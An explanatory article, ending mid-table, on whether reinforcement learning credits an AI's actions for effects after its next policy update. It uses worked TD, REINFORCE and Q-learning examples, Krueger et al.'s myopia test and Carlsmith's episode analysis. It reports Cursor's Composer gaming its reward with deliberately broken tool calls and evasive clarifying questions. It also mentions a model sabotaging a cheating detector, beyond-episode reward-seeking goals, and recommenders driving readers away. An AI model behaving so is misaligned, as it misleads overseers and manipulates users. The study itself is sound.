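# Can learned value functions and replayed data reward an AI system for effects that come after its next update?

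## Background: policies, updates, value functions and stored experience

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program makes a series of decisions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself so that decisions followed by high reward become more likely. Engineers use it to train game players, robots, pricing systems and the chat assistants built on large language models. The system acts for a while, a learning algorithm updates its parameters, and the updated system acts again. The effects of earlier actions can persist after an update. For example, a user who got a poor answer on Monday may come back annoyed on Tuesday, when a different version of the assistant is answering. Whether Tuesday's events ever lead training to make the Monday answer more or less likely depends mainly on how the algorithm estimates future reward and what it does with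 old data.

### States, actions and returns

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard set-up as a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation of the environment's state, picks an action, and then receives a reward, which is a single number. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, written π. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes its parameters, written θ. A policy usually gives probabilities instead of a fixed choice, so π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s.

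State and observation can differ. For example, a customer-support assistant observes only the text of the conversation so far. The state also includes everything else that affects what comes next, such as the user's mood and memory of last week's conversation, which the assistant can't see. Much of the theory assumes that the observation reveals the whole state, in which case the problem is called a Markov decision process. Murphy notes that when the observation doesn't reveal the whole state, a policy that uses only the current observation is generally no longer the best available.

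An episode is a stretch of interaction that ends in a terminal state, after which a new one begins from a fresh starting point. For the support assistant, each conversation is an episode, and its length depends on what the user and the assistant say. If a grader gives each conversation one score between 0 and 1 when it closes, the reward is zero at every step except the last. Murphy writes the reward for language-model training in the same form, with one step per token (a word or piece of a word). Treating each conversation as a fresh start is an idealisation, since the same user may return. Other tasks have no natural end, and the literature calls them continuing or continual tasks.

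What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and after 17 steps 0.84. One can also read the discount as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction stops at the next step, which gives the agent a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. At ten steps a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent completely myopic. The formula counts time in steps and has no term for updates, so it treats rₜ₊₂ the same whether or not the policy that chose the action at step t has been updated by then.

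### The training loop

Most RL algorithms repeat four steps:

1. Run the current policy with its parameters fixed, and record the observations, actions and rewards. This record is a rollout.
2. Compute a change to the parameters from the record and apply it. This is the policy update.
3. Discard the record, or put it in a store of past experience, the replay buffer.
4. Run the changed policy and collect again.

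*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) treats "episode", "trajectory" and "rollout" as synonyms. "Rollout" also has a narrower sense, the experience collected for one update, which is useful to distinguish because an update can happen before an episode ends. REINFORCE, the oldest of the policy-gradient algorithms discussed below, samples a complete episode and then updates. The simplest one-step actor-critic method updates after every action. A common form of Q-learning alternates a fixed number of environment steps with a fixed number of gradient steps, regardless of where episodes end. If the support assistant's learner works in one of the latter two ways, its policy may change partway through a conversation, while the update itself leaves the user, the ticket and the text so far unchanged.

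Many deployed systems have no next update, because their operators freeze the parameters after training. Rawat's survey gives the example of the ride-hailing company DiDi, whose dispatch system learned a value function from historical trips and then ran with fixed weights. A hotel revenue-management system in the same survey instead updated its estimates from realised returns after each completed episode of live operation. Such a system has no last update, so every action is followed by a later version of the policy.

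### The policy gradient

The most direct way to improve a policy is to try actions and make the successful ones more probable. For a single action a in state s, followed by return G, the REINFORCE update is (leaving out a further discount weight that the textbook version carries)

θ ← θ + η · G · ∇ log π(a|s)

The learning rate η is a small number that sets the step size. The gradient ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of the action just taken. Multiplying it by the return makes the update large after a good outcome and small after a poor one, and reverses it if the return is negative. The algorithm uses only the recorded actions and the rewards that came after them, so it doesn't require knowledge of how the environment works. The formula leaves out rewards from before the action, since the action cannot affect them.

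Suppose the support assistant opens by either asking a clarifying question or answering at once, each with probability one half. A single parameter θ controls the choice through a logistic function, and raising θ makes asking more likely. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 when the assistant asks and −0.5 when it answers. Suppose also that asking earns a return of 8 and answering a return of 7 (on a ten-point scale, for easier arithmetic). A conversation that opens with the question raises θ by 4 times the learning rate, and one that opens with an answer lowers it by 3.5 times the learning rate. The average change is +0.25 times the learning rate, which is in the right direction. But the individual updates are much larger than this average and have opposite signs, so a learner with few samples can easily move θ the wrong way.

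The learner can reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline from the return. A baseline is a number that does not depend on the action, typically an estimate of the return to expect from that state. With a baseline of 7.5, the question scores +0.5 and the answer −0.5, and both cases now push θ up by exactly 0.25, so the noise is gone. A baseline never changes the average push, because the action probabilities sum to one and whatever the baseline adds to the push for one action it takes away, on average, from the others. In practice the baseline may be a learned value function or an average over samples. GRPO, the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, has the language model generate a group of answers to the same prompt (often about eight) and subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward.

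### Waiting for the outcome, or estimating it

A value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s if the agent follows a particular policy from there on. An action-value function Q(s, a) gives the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. When the policy changes, the true values change too, but an estimate learned earlier stays the same until training corrects it.

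There are two basic ways to learn such a function. Monte Carlo estimation waits until the episode is over, adds up the rewards, and moves the estimate part of the way toward the observed return. Temporal-difference (TD) learning waits for only one step. It takes the one reward that has arrived, adds the current estimate of everything after it, and uses the sum as its target. The gap between this target and the old estimate is the TD error:

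δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and the update is V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + η δₜ. Learning an estimate from a later estimate in this way is called bootstrapping. (Economists, as Rawat warns, know the word for an unrelated resampling method.) *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the error with a drive home that should take 30 minutes. Ten minutes in, the driver meets roadworks, and the navigation system now shows 35 minutes to go. The new total is 45, so the error is +15 minutes, and the driver can correct the original forecast on the spot instead of on arrival.

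For a worked case, let every support conversation pass through two states, "opened" and then "diagnosed", and close with a score of 1. Set γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, and start both values at zero. In the first conversation the step from "opened" to "diagnosed" earns nothing and leads to a state with an estimated value of zero, so its TD error is zero. The final step has an error of 1, which lifts V(diagnosed) to 0.5. In the second conversation the opening step still earns nothing, but it now leads to a state valued at 0.5. Its error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and V(opened) rises to 0.225. Continuing in this way gives:

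| After conversation | V(opened), TD | V(diagnosed), TD | V(opened), Monte Carlo | V(diagnosed), Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.788 | 0.875 |
| Limit | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Both methods reach the same values here. The Monte Carlo learner raised V(opened) after the first conversation because that conversation ended well. The TD learner raised it during the second conversation, using an estimate from the first. A bootstrapped target therefore brings in information from outside the experience being evaluated, unlike a Monte Carlo return. The Monte Carlo return is correct on average but noisy, since it adds up many random rewards. The one-step target is much less noisy, but it is wrong whenever the estimate inside it is wrong. Intermediate methods count several observed rewards before switching to the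 estimate. Generalized advantage estimation, used in the popular algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization), combines estimates of all these lengths.

Nothing should follow the last step of an episode, so the environment sends the learner a terminal flag, and the learner sets the value of the next state to zero. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) describes a terminal state as equivalent to one that loops back to itself forever with zero reward. Suppose an engineer leaves out the flag, and the learner treats the opening of the next conversation as the state that follows the last step. The values must now satisfy V(opened) = 0.9 × V(diagnosed) and V(diagnosed) = 1 + 0.9 × V(opened), which gives about 4.7 and 5.3 instead of 0.9 and 1. The rewards are the same, but the estimates now cover all future conversations as well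 as the present one.

### Q-learning and actor-critic methods

Value estimates can drive behaviour in two ways. Q-learning dispenses with a separate policy and learns action values by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest Q, and now and then a random one so that it keeps exploring. Murphy works through an example with three states in a row and a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 1. In the first episode only the final move acquires value, 1. In the second episode the move before it acquires 0.9, and in the third the one before that acquires 0.81. Credit travels backward one state per episode. With γ = 0 it would not travel at all. The rule then shrinks to Q ← Q + η(r − Q), a running average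 of the immediate rewards that have followed each action.

Actor-critic methods train an explicit policy, the actor, and a value function, the critic. The tutorial *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) describes the simplest version, which uses the same TD error to update both. The critic uses it to correct its value estimate, and the actor uses it in place of the return in REINFORCE. An action can therefore become more probable before any reward arrives, if it leads to a state to which the critic assigns a high value. In the second support conversation above, the opening move earned no reward but had a TD error of +0.45, so an actor trained on that error would make the move more likely.

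### On-policy and off-policy learning, and why old data is useful

An on-policy method learns about the policy that is currently collecting the data. After each update, the old rollouts come from a policy that no longer exists, so the learner has to collect new ones. REINFORCE and PPO are on-policy, although PPO's objective compares the current policy with the slightly older one that produced the batch. An off-policy method can learn about one policy from the actions of another, such as an earlier version of the same policy, a human demonstrator or an unrelated program. Q-learning is the standard example. Actor-critic methods can be either, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes.

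Off-policy learning is attractive mostly because it saves money. Conversations with real users, robot hours and long software tasks cost money, and an on-policy learner uses each one briefly and then discards it. With a replay buffer, each recorded step can contribute to many updates. Murphy adds that random draws from the buffer mix experience from different moments, and that a neural network trains more stably on such a mixture than on a run of nearly identical neighbouring steps. However, off-policy learning can be unstable in another way. When a learner combines a neural network, bootstrapping and data from a different policy, its value estimates can diverge, even in small problems where every true value is zero. When policy-gradient methods reuse old data, the recorded actions no longer occur with the same probabilities, and the methods usually correct for this with importance weights.

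Q-learning needs no such correction for its one-step update. A buffer entry holds a state, an action, a reward and a next state. If the recorded state contains everything that the reward and the next state depend on, the entry remains a valid sample of how the environment behaves, whichever policy chose the action. Given enough visits to every state and action, a table for the values and a suitably shrinking learning rate, Q-learning then provably converges to the optimal values. The support assistant's recorded states do not contain everything the reward and next state depend on. A conversation in last month's buffer shows how a user responded after weeks of dealing with last month's assistant, but the recorded text leaves those weeks out. A user who has spent those weeks with the current assistant may give the same reply to the same visible text a different score.

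## Influence, credit and incentive across an update

A cross-update effect of an action is any consequence that occurs after the first policy change following the action. For example, if a support assistant gives a user a poor answer on Monday and the user gives the updated version a low score on Tuesday, that score is partly a cross-update effect of Monday's answer. The definition doesn't depend on where episodes begin and end. If a learner updates after every action, almost everything an action causes is a cross-update effect, even within one conversation.

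Cross-update credit is a change that training makes to an action's probability because of the action's cross-update effects. Researchers often use "credit" more loosely. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) collects half a dozen descriptions from the literature and treats credit assignment as the problem of estimating an action's influence on an outcome. But a researcher can estimate that influence without training on the estimate, so the narrower definition is more useful for questions about training. Whether the trained system aims at the later effect is a separate question. A system aims at an effect if it chooses the action because it predicts the effect and would choose differently if the prediction changed.

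An answer can influence later scores without receiving credit for them. If the assistant learns by REINFORCE from each conversation's own score, only Monday's score determines whether Monday's answer becomes more or less likely. A low score on Tuesday counts against whatever the assistant did on Tuesday, even if that was sensible.

Training can credit an action for its later effects without the policy aiming at them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents a test in which the policy is a single number that sets the probability of one of two actions. Some training procedures push that number toward the action whose benefit comes only later, even though a single number can't represent a prediction about the future.

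A system can also aim at later effects for which training gave it no credit. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of collecting coins over all time, perhaps because that goal is simpler, and score just as well. The 2026 essay *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* applies the idea to models that want reward itself. Pretraining text tends to refer to an AI by its model name, as one individual, so a model may start out caring about reward for every copy of itself, including later ones. Among near-future reward-seeking models, the essay's personal estimates are 45% for those that care about reward beyond the current episode and 55% for those that don't. The essay has little direct evidence. In its main example, a transcript shows a model sabotaging a cheating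 detector that would not be used on its current task, but researchers had built that model to cheat.

### Four routes past an update

The most familiar way for a system's actions to have effects after an update is through an environment that persists. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed RL systems should never stop learning, uses the term action-induced non-stationarity for cases where a system's past actions change what it will observe in future. Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news recommender with two such effects. Showing a reader an article raises that type of reader's interest in the topic, and readers who like what they see visit more often. After a few hundred steps, nearly all the visitors typically belonged to one type. The researchers wrote both effects into the simulation, so it can't be used to measure how strong they are among real readers.

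A memory file is also part of the persisting environment. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes a language-model agent by two quantities, its parameters θ and a retained state s that holds memories and skills. When the model is frozen, learning changes only s. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests such agents, which build a memory store from feedback as simple as one correct-or-incorrect verdict per task. In one experiment, two different models each read the store that the other had built. While the parameters stay frozen, there is no policy update. But when a developer replaces or retrains the model and keeps the file, the old version's notes shape what the new version does.

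An AI system can also influence its later updates through stored data. The system *CLaaS* (2026), for example, collects an agent's live rollouts in a replay buffer and trains on them while the agent stays in use. If an assistant always answers at once, such a buffer will hold no record from it of how users respond to clarifying questions, and later updates will have no data for estimating the value of asking.

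An action also affects the policy's new parameters, because the learner computes the update from it. The assistant in the earlier example starts out equally likely to ask a question (return 8) or answer at once (return 7). With a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline, REINFORCE raises θ from 0 to 0.4 if the assistant asks on Monday, and the chance of asking on Tuesday becomes 60%. If it answers at once, θ falls to −0.35 and the chance becomes 41%. Tuesday's expected return is 7.60 after asking on Monday and 7.41 after answering, so asking is worth an extra 0.19 on Tuesday, entirely through the changed parameters. REINFORCE doesn't count this 0.19, because it multiplies Monday's gradient only by Monday's return.

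Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, measure this kind of influence in PPO. They define a record's influence as how the final policy would change if that record were removed from one training batch and the rest of training, including the collection of new data, were replayed. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, they found records that looked harmful within their own round of training but helped in the long run. A record affects later training partly through the parameters and partly through the data that the changed policy goes on to collect. In a test over two consecutive rounds with simulated robots, an estimate that used only the parameter path predicted the measured effects of removing data about as well as the full estimate did. The rank correlations were 0.191 for the parameter-only estimate and 0.192 for the full estimate on one robot, and 0.218 for both on the other.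 These correlations are low, and the simulators reset between episodes, so the result is little evidence about influence that passes through users who remember earlier interactions.

PPO doesn't compute this influence, so measuring it doesn't by itself give any credit. Liu and colleagues also built RINSE, a filter that drops training records based on an approximation of this influence. When the filter is running, a record's estimated effect after later updates helps decide whether the learner trains on it.

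Finally, an action can change the critic's parameters. In the earlier worked example of TD learning, the opening move of the second conversation had a positive TD error only because the first conversation had ended well. If the first had ended with a score of 0, the error would also have been 0. The assistant's actions in the first conversation changed the critic, and therefore how the learner judged the second conversation's opening move, but the credit goes to that opening move.

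### What credit requires

For training to credit an action with a cross-update effect, three conditions must hold:

1. The later consequence must enter a training target, either as an observed reward or through an estimate that the learner has fitted to such rewards.
2. The target must be tied to the earlier action. Usually the learner attaches the target to the recorded action itself. It may also attach it to a later choice of the same action, if both choices share a table entry or parameters.
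3. Nothing may cut the link between the action and the consequence. A terminal flag, a reset of the environment or a discount factor of zero can each cut it.

For a target made of observed rewards, one can write the third condition as a weight. The reward that arrives k steps after step t counts toward the target for step t with weight

γᵏ × (1 − dₜ)(1 − dₜ₊₁) … (1 − dₜ₊ₖ₋₁)

where d is 1 at a step with a terminal flag and 0 at every other step. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37. A single terminal flag anywhere in between makes the weight zero, and so does γ = 0. A reset works on the environment instead of the formula: it wipes out the annoyed user or the memory file, so that no consequence remains to be counted.

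Blocking one path by which later reward can reinforce an action leaves other paths open. Setting γ = 0 keeps tomorrow's reward out of the target for today's action, but that reward still enters the target for tomorrow's action. If today's action increases tomorrow's reward, and the agent repeats the action tomorrow and updates the same table entry, then today's action has helped raise its own estimated value. This is how a supposedly myopic Q-learner can learn to cooperate with its later self.

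Notes that a model writes for itself illustrate the second condition. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of a coding model by Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. On long tasks the model works in several stretches, ending each with a summary from which the next continues. Training applies the final reward to every token in the chain, including the summaries, so helpful summaries become more likely and those that lose important information become less likely. If the model instead leaves an equally helpful note in a file, a later version might open it the next week while working on another task. That week's reward enters a training target, but the learner ties it only to that week's tokens, so the note gets no credit.

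A delayed reward can meet all three conditions without any value function. Suppose the developers score Monday's conversation by whether the user renews a subscription at the end of the month, and attach that score to Monday's record. If the policy is updated nightly, it will have changed about thirty times by then. Training on the record still makes Monday's answer more or less likely depending on whether the user renewed, which partly reflects their experience with the later versions.

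Credit for later reward can also be partial. An action that reduces reward by 0.5 now and increases it by 1 later is worth learning only if the later reward has a weight above 0.5. With a weight of 0.37, the learner gives some credit for the later reward but still learns to avoid the action.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish whether an incentive exists from whether a learner responds to it. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner that, given enough capacity and experience, would pick up the behaviour at a rate above chance; otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. In the news example, a recommender scored on predicting clicks would do better if hard-to-predict readers left, so an incentive to drive them away is present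 whatever the algorithm. A learner trained only on the accuracy of each prediction gets no signal about which readers return, so the incentive is hidden from it.

The researchers then added population-based training, a procedure that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. They used 20 recommenders and copied every ten steps, ranking them by accuracy. Accuracy rose faster, and the mix of readers and the readers' interests shifted faster. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Below that level, there was less shift with copying than with ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can detect the incentive. If so, the weak learners have a revealed incentive that they don't pursue. However, a narrower readership is also easier to predict, so high accuracy may be partly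 a result of the shift rather than of skill.

"Pursued" describes behaviour and leaves open whether the system aims at anything. The recommender is a small network that predicts clicks, and it could drive readers away without representing that they might leave. Hiding an incentive also does not forbid the behaviour. A recommender with no incentive to change people's tastes may still change them by accident, and it has no incentive to preserve them either. Krueger and colleagues often prefer having no incentive either way, because people's tastes should be free to change for good reasons.

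### Two meanings of "episode"

When asked how far into the future training rewards an action's effects, developers often point to the episode. Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of the word. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user, at the end of which the designers give a reward. The incentivized episode is the period after an action during which the action's consequences can affect the training signal. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can be far shorter than six months but not longer, because nothing after July 1 could have affected an update.

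Designers cannot infer the incentivized episode from the intuitive one. In Carlsmith's example, an agent can each day either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent, and the designers call each day an episode. If training pushes the agent toward giving, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. Whether training does this depends on the algorithm. In tests of a similar problem, a plain policy gradient method learned to take the reward, while Q-learning sometimes learned to give.

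A selection step outside the ordinary learner can also reward effects beyond what looks like a single episode. Carlsmith imagines a thousand agents that each play a hundred games of StarCraft, with ordinary updates along the way, after which the developers keep the agent that does best in the final game. Each game looks like an episode, but the selection would favour an agent that could sacrifice early games to do better in the last one. Even without such a step, training a language model on whole texts shapes the computation at each position partly by how much it helps to predict later tokens, though someone might call the prediction of one token an episode. Carlsmith recommends looking closely at the training process and running experiments, and he describes his understanding of some of the RL details as hazy.

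It is unclear how this definition applies to critics. Carlsmith discusses a human grader who predicts how many coins an action will eventually bring and rewards it immediately, and he chooses not to count such predictions as causal sensitivity. A critic's estimate is also a prediction, but the learner fitted the critic to what happened after earlier, similar actions, and some of those events may have come after an update. If so, the training signal is causally sensitive to the later consequences of those earlier actions, though not yet to those of the latest one. When the system takes an action repeatedly, this is enough for the action's effects across updates to change how likely the system is to take it.

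The definition also allows for long-term goals, and even for training pressure toward them. If managers reward a model today for decisions that look good for profit in ten years, the model may earn the most reward today by caring about profit in ten years. Carlsmith still calls such a goal "beyond-episode", because what happens in year ten doesn't affect the training signal.

Either kind of episode can span many policy updates or end before the next one. In the subscription example, the incentivized episode lasts up to a month and includes up to about thirty updates. If updates are nightly and each conversation gets its own score, the incentivized episode ends before the next update.

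### A coding assistant with a new version every few hours

Cursor has published two accounts of training on live users. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) covers Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases a new version, collects users' reactions to it, and uses them to compute the next update with a policy gradient method. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified version of the reward, a suggestion scores 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing scores 0. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

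Suppose a suggestion has a 20% chance of being accepted. Showing it has an expected reward of 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.05. Suppose also that seeing it would get the programmer used to suggestions of this kind, which would make each of ten suggestions the next day one percentage point more likely to be accepted. Each of those would earn 0.01 more on average, or 0.10 in all, so the total effect of showing the first suggestion would be +0.05. The incentive to show it is present, but the learner ties the next day's rewards to the next day's suggestions, which come from a later version, so the second condition fails and the incentive stays hidden. The intuitive and the incentivized episode are roughly the same here, one suggestion and the programmer's reaction to it. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and allows for jumps to other places in the code with further suggestions, which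 may extend the incentivized episode to a short chain of edits.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, handles longer tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, and that users typically react within an hour of a suggested edit. Most reactions therefore arrive before the next version, but the codebase containing the edit lasts much longer. The engineers want to keep the data fully or almost fully on-policy, because the signal is noisy and older data would make over-optimization more likely.

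Two failures in this system show how closely a learner can follow incentives created by the details of its data pipeline, without any credit from beyond an update. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls (requests to read a file or run a command, for instance). Composer learned to produce a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Training would produce this even if the system weren't protecting itself from the next update, because on hard tasks it made valid attempts less likely but never did the same to broken calls, so their share grew. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

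Cursor expects agents to work longer in the background, with users returning only every few hours or less often. A user's verdict can then easily arrive after Cursor has replaced the version that did the work. Cursor could delay its updates or train on records from an older policy. If it trains on the old records, the earlier version's actions will receive credit for consequences that came after an update, as in the subscription example. A session could also begin under one version and end under the next. If Cursor then applied its rule from simulated training, which gives every token in the chain the same final reward, the first version's summaries would gain or lose probability depending on what the second version did with them.

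Jackson and colleagues do not specify whether the live training uses a critic (a learned value function). A method like GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, but a live user normally gets only one, so a critic would be a natural substitute for that comparison. With a critic, whether credit crosses an update would also depend on where Cursor places the terminal flag, which could be after each edit, at the end of a session, or not at all while the user keeps working on the same code.

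## Why a policy gradient without a bootstrapped critic gives no such credit

The two-action test by Krueger and colleagues is simple enough to work out by hand. It is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

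### The unit test

At each step the learner either cooperates or defects. Its reward depends on this choice and on the one it made a step earlier:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current step's reward by 1/2 in either row and raises the next step's reward by 1 in either column. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2.

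The learner's previous action is a hidden state that affects the reward. The learner observes nothing, so its policy is a single probability p of defecting, which a parameter θ sets through a logistic function. The first hidden state is set by a coin flip. If the learner updates after every step, the whole benefit of cooperating comes after its next update.

Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero. A learner passes the test by defecting and fails if it cooperates more often than it defects. Defection counts as the good result because the test checks whether a learner that its designers meant to be myopic really is. A designer might want a myopic news recommender, for example, because it would gain nothing by changing its future readers. Cooperating lowers the learner's immediate reward by 1/2. Without that loss, a myopic learner might cooperate by chance.

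### What the gradient contains

With a discount factor of zero, REINFORCE multiplies the immediate reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken. This gradient, often called the score, is 1 − p when the learner defects and −p when it cooperates. The reward has two parts. One part, h, comes from the hidden state and is +1/2 after cooperation and −1/2 after defection. The other is the cost of 1/2 for cooperating now. The expected change in θ, leaving out the learning rate, is

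h × [p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−p)] + (−1/2) × (1 − p)(−p) = 0 + ½ p(1 − p)

The term in square brackets is the average score, which is always zero. OpenAI's tutorial Spinning Up calls this the "Expected Grad-Log-Prob Lemma". The benefit of past cooperation therefore drops out, and only the cost remains. Since ½ p(1 − p) is positive, the learner moves toward defecting, whatever it did last time.

The step that matters is taking h outside the brackets. The previous action did influence the present one, because the last update changed p. But once p is fixed, the learner draws its next action afresh, and the draw has no further connection with the previous action. So h is the same number whichever action comes up. With p = 1/2 the updates are:

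| Hidden state | Change in θ if it defects | Change in θ if it cooperates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | +0.25 | 0 | +0.125 |
| Defected last time | −0.25 | +0.5 | +0.125 |

If p stays fixed, the learner earns −p/2 per step on average, and this average changes with θ at a rate of −½ p(1 − p). REINFORCE with a discount of zero raises θ on average, which lowers long-run reward. If the learner also counted the next step's reward with weight w, the expected change in θ would be (½ − w) p(1 − p), so it would learn to cooperate when w is above ½.

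### Does a good starting position reinforce the policy that led to it?

Carlsmith was not sure why a plain policy gradient would learn to keep the 1 in his daily example instead of giving 10 to the next day's agent. The agent doesn't know whether yesterday's agent gave it anything. If yesterday's agent did give, today's reward is far above expectation, whatever today's agent does. If training strengthens behaviour in proportion to how far reward exceeds expectation, it might strengthen a policy of giving, because that policy tends to produce such high-reward days.

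Suppose the agent keeps or gives with equal probability, so that half of all days begin with a gift. The baseline is the average reward, 5.5, and a higher θ now makes keeping more likely. On a day with a gift, keeping earns 11 and giving earns 10, which are 5.5 and 4.5 above the baseline. Keeping therefore changes θ by +2.75 and giving changes it by −2.25, for an average of +0.25. On a day without a gift, the two rewards are 4.5 and 5.5 below the baseline, so keeping changes θ by −2.25 and giving changes it by +2.75, and the average is again +0.25. The gift makes the individual updates large, but their average still favours keeping.

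The surplus gives no net push toward giving, even for an agent that already gives 90% of the time. Most of that agent's days are good, and on most good days it gives again, so the surplus reinforces giving nine times as often as keeping. But the score is larger for unlikely actions, so each reinforcement of keeping moves θ by 0.9 times the surplus, while each reinforcement of giving moves it by only 0.1 times the surplus in the other direction. The two effects cancel on average: 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.

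The noise does slow learning. In the fifty-fifty case, single updates vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2.5, ten times the average. If the policy were held fixed for a hundred days, the random error in the average update would still be as large as the push toward keeping. A single run with a high learning rate can therefore drift toward giving for a while.

The argument also requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the present action. Suppose the learner in the unit test collects N consecutive steps and subtracts their average reward from each step's reward. That average depends on the present action because it includes the next step's reward, which is higher if the learner cooperates now. Subtracting it therefore counts the benefit of cooperating against cooperation, and the push toward defecting grows by a factor of 1 + 1/N at every step except the last. With eight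 steps, the push is an eighth stronger.

In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn chose an action-dependent baseline, which subtracts the estimated value of the action taken. In their example with two possible outputs, worth 1 and 0.5, the learner ends up choosing the better one about 63% of the time, whereas an ordinary baseline would let that probability approach 100%.

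### When the action carries information about the hidden state

The hidden state drops out only if the present action is independent of it, given everything the learner uses to compute the score. Suppose the system repeats its last action with probability ρ and otherwise draws a new one, but the learner computes the score as if every action were a new draw. Cooperation then occurs more often in steps that follow cooperation, where rewards are higher. The expected change in θ becomes (½ − ρ) p(1 − p), so a learner with a discount of zero learns to cooperate if ρ exceeds ½.

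Memory alone doesn't have this effect. If the policy sees its last action and the learner computes the score from the probabilities the policy used, the average score is zero for each possible memory, and defecting wins in both hidden states. So if an agent remembers its past in a private file, the learner needs to compute the probability of each action given the file's contents.

Turner and Einhorn also trained a small transformer on a similar game with different payoffs. The transformer could read its own history of moves. They used PPO and included rewards beyond the present step, so it wasn't meant to be myopic. It quickly learned to alternate between cooperating and defecting, the best strategy for those payoffs. It received a payoff of −1.76 instead of −0.74 at one step in order to get 2 at the next.

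Averaging over several policies can also connect the action to the hidden state, even if each policy on its own makes fresh draws. Take one policy that cooperates 90% of the time and another that cooperates 10% of the time, and collect equally many steps from each in the unit test:

| | Average reward when cooperating | Average reward when defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperative policy | −0.10 | 0.40 |
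| Mostly defecting policy | −0.90 | −0.40 |
| Both pooled | −0.18 | −0.32 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more reward than cooperating under either policy, yet cooperating looks better in the pooled data because most of the cooperative steps come from the first policy, which usually starts from a good state. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. A learner that averages rewards by action, ignoring which policy produced them, can therefore come to favour cooperation. Q-learning with a discount of zero sometimes did so in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

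### Selection among many learners

In the experiments, REINFORCE passed the test because it almost never learned to cooperate at learning rates between 0.01 and 1. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, the copying procedure from their news experiment, as an outer loop around the learners. Every T steps, the outer loop ranked the learners by their reward on the latest step, replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changed the learning rates. Many of these populations failed the test. They failed more often when the population was large (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and when the interval between rounds of copying was short. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

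The outer loop favours cooperation because it compares whole policies, each in the situation it has created. A learner that defects 20% of the time averages a reward of −0.1 per step, and one that defects 80% of the time averages −0.4. The first learner therefore tends to rank higher, even though the gradient inside each learner pushes toward defecting.

Some populations failed even with T = 1, when the outer loop never looks at more than one step of reward. An example in the paper's appendix helps to explain this. Five learners always cooperate, with no gradient updates, until learner A switches to defecting. The appendix describes the first two steps, and applying the same rules further gives:

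| Step | A | B | Other three | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | B becomes a copy of A |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | no change in behaviour |
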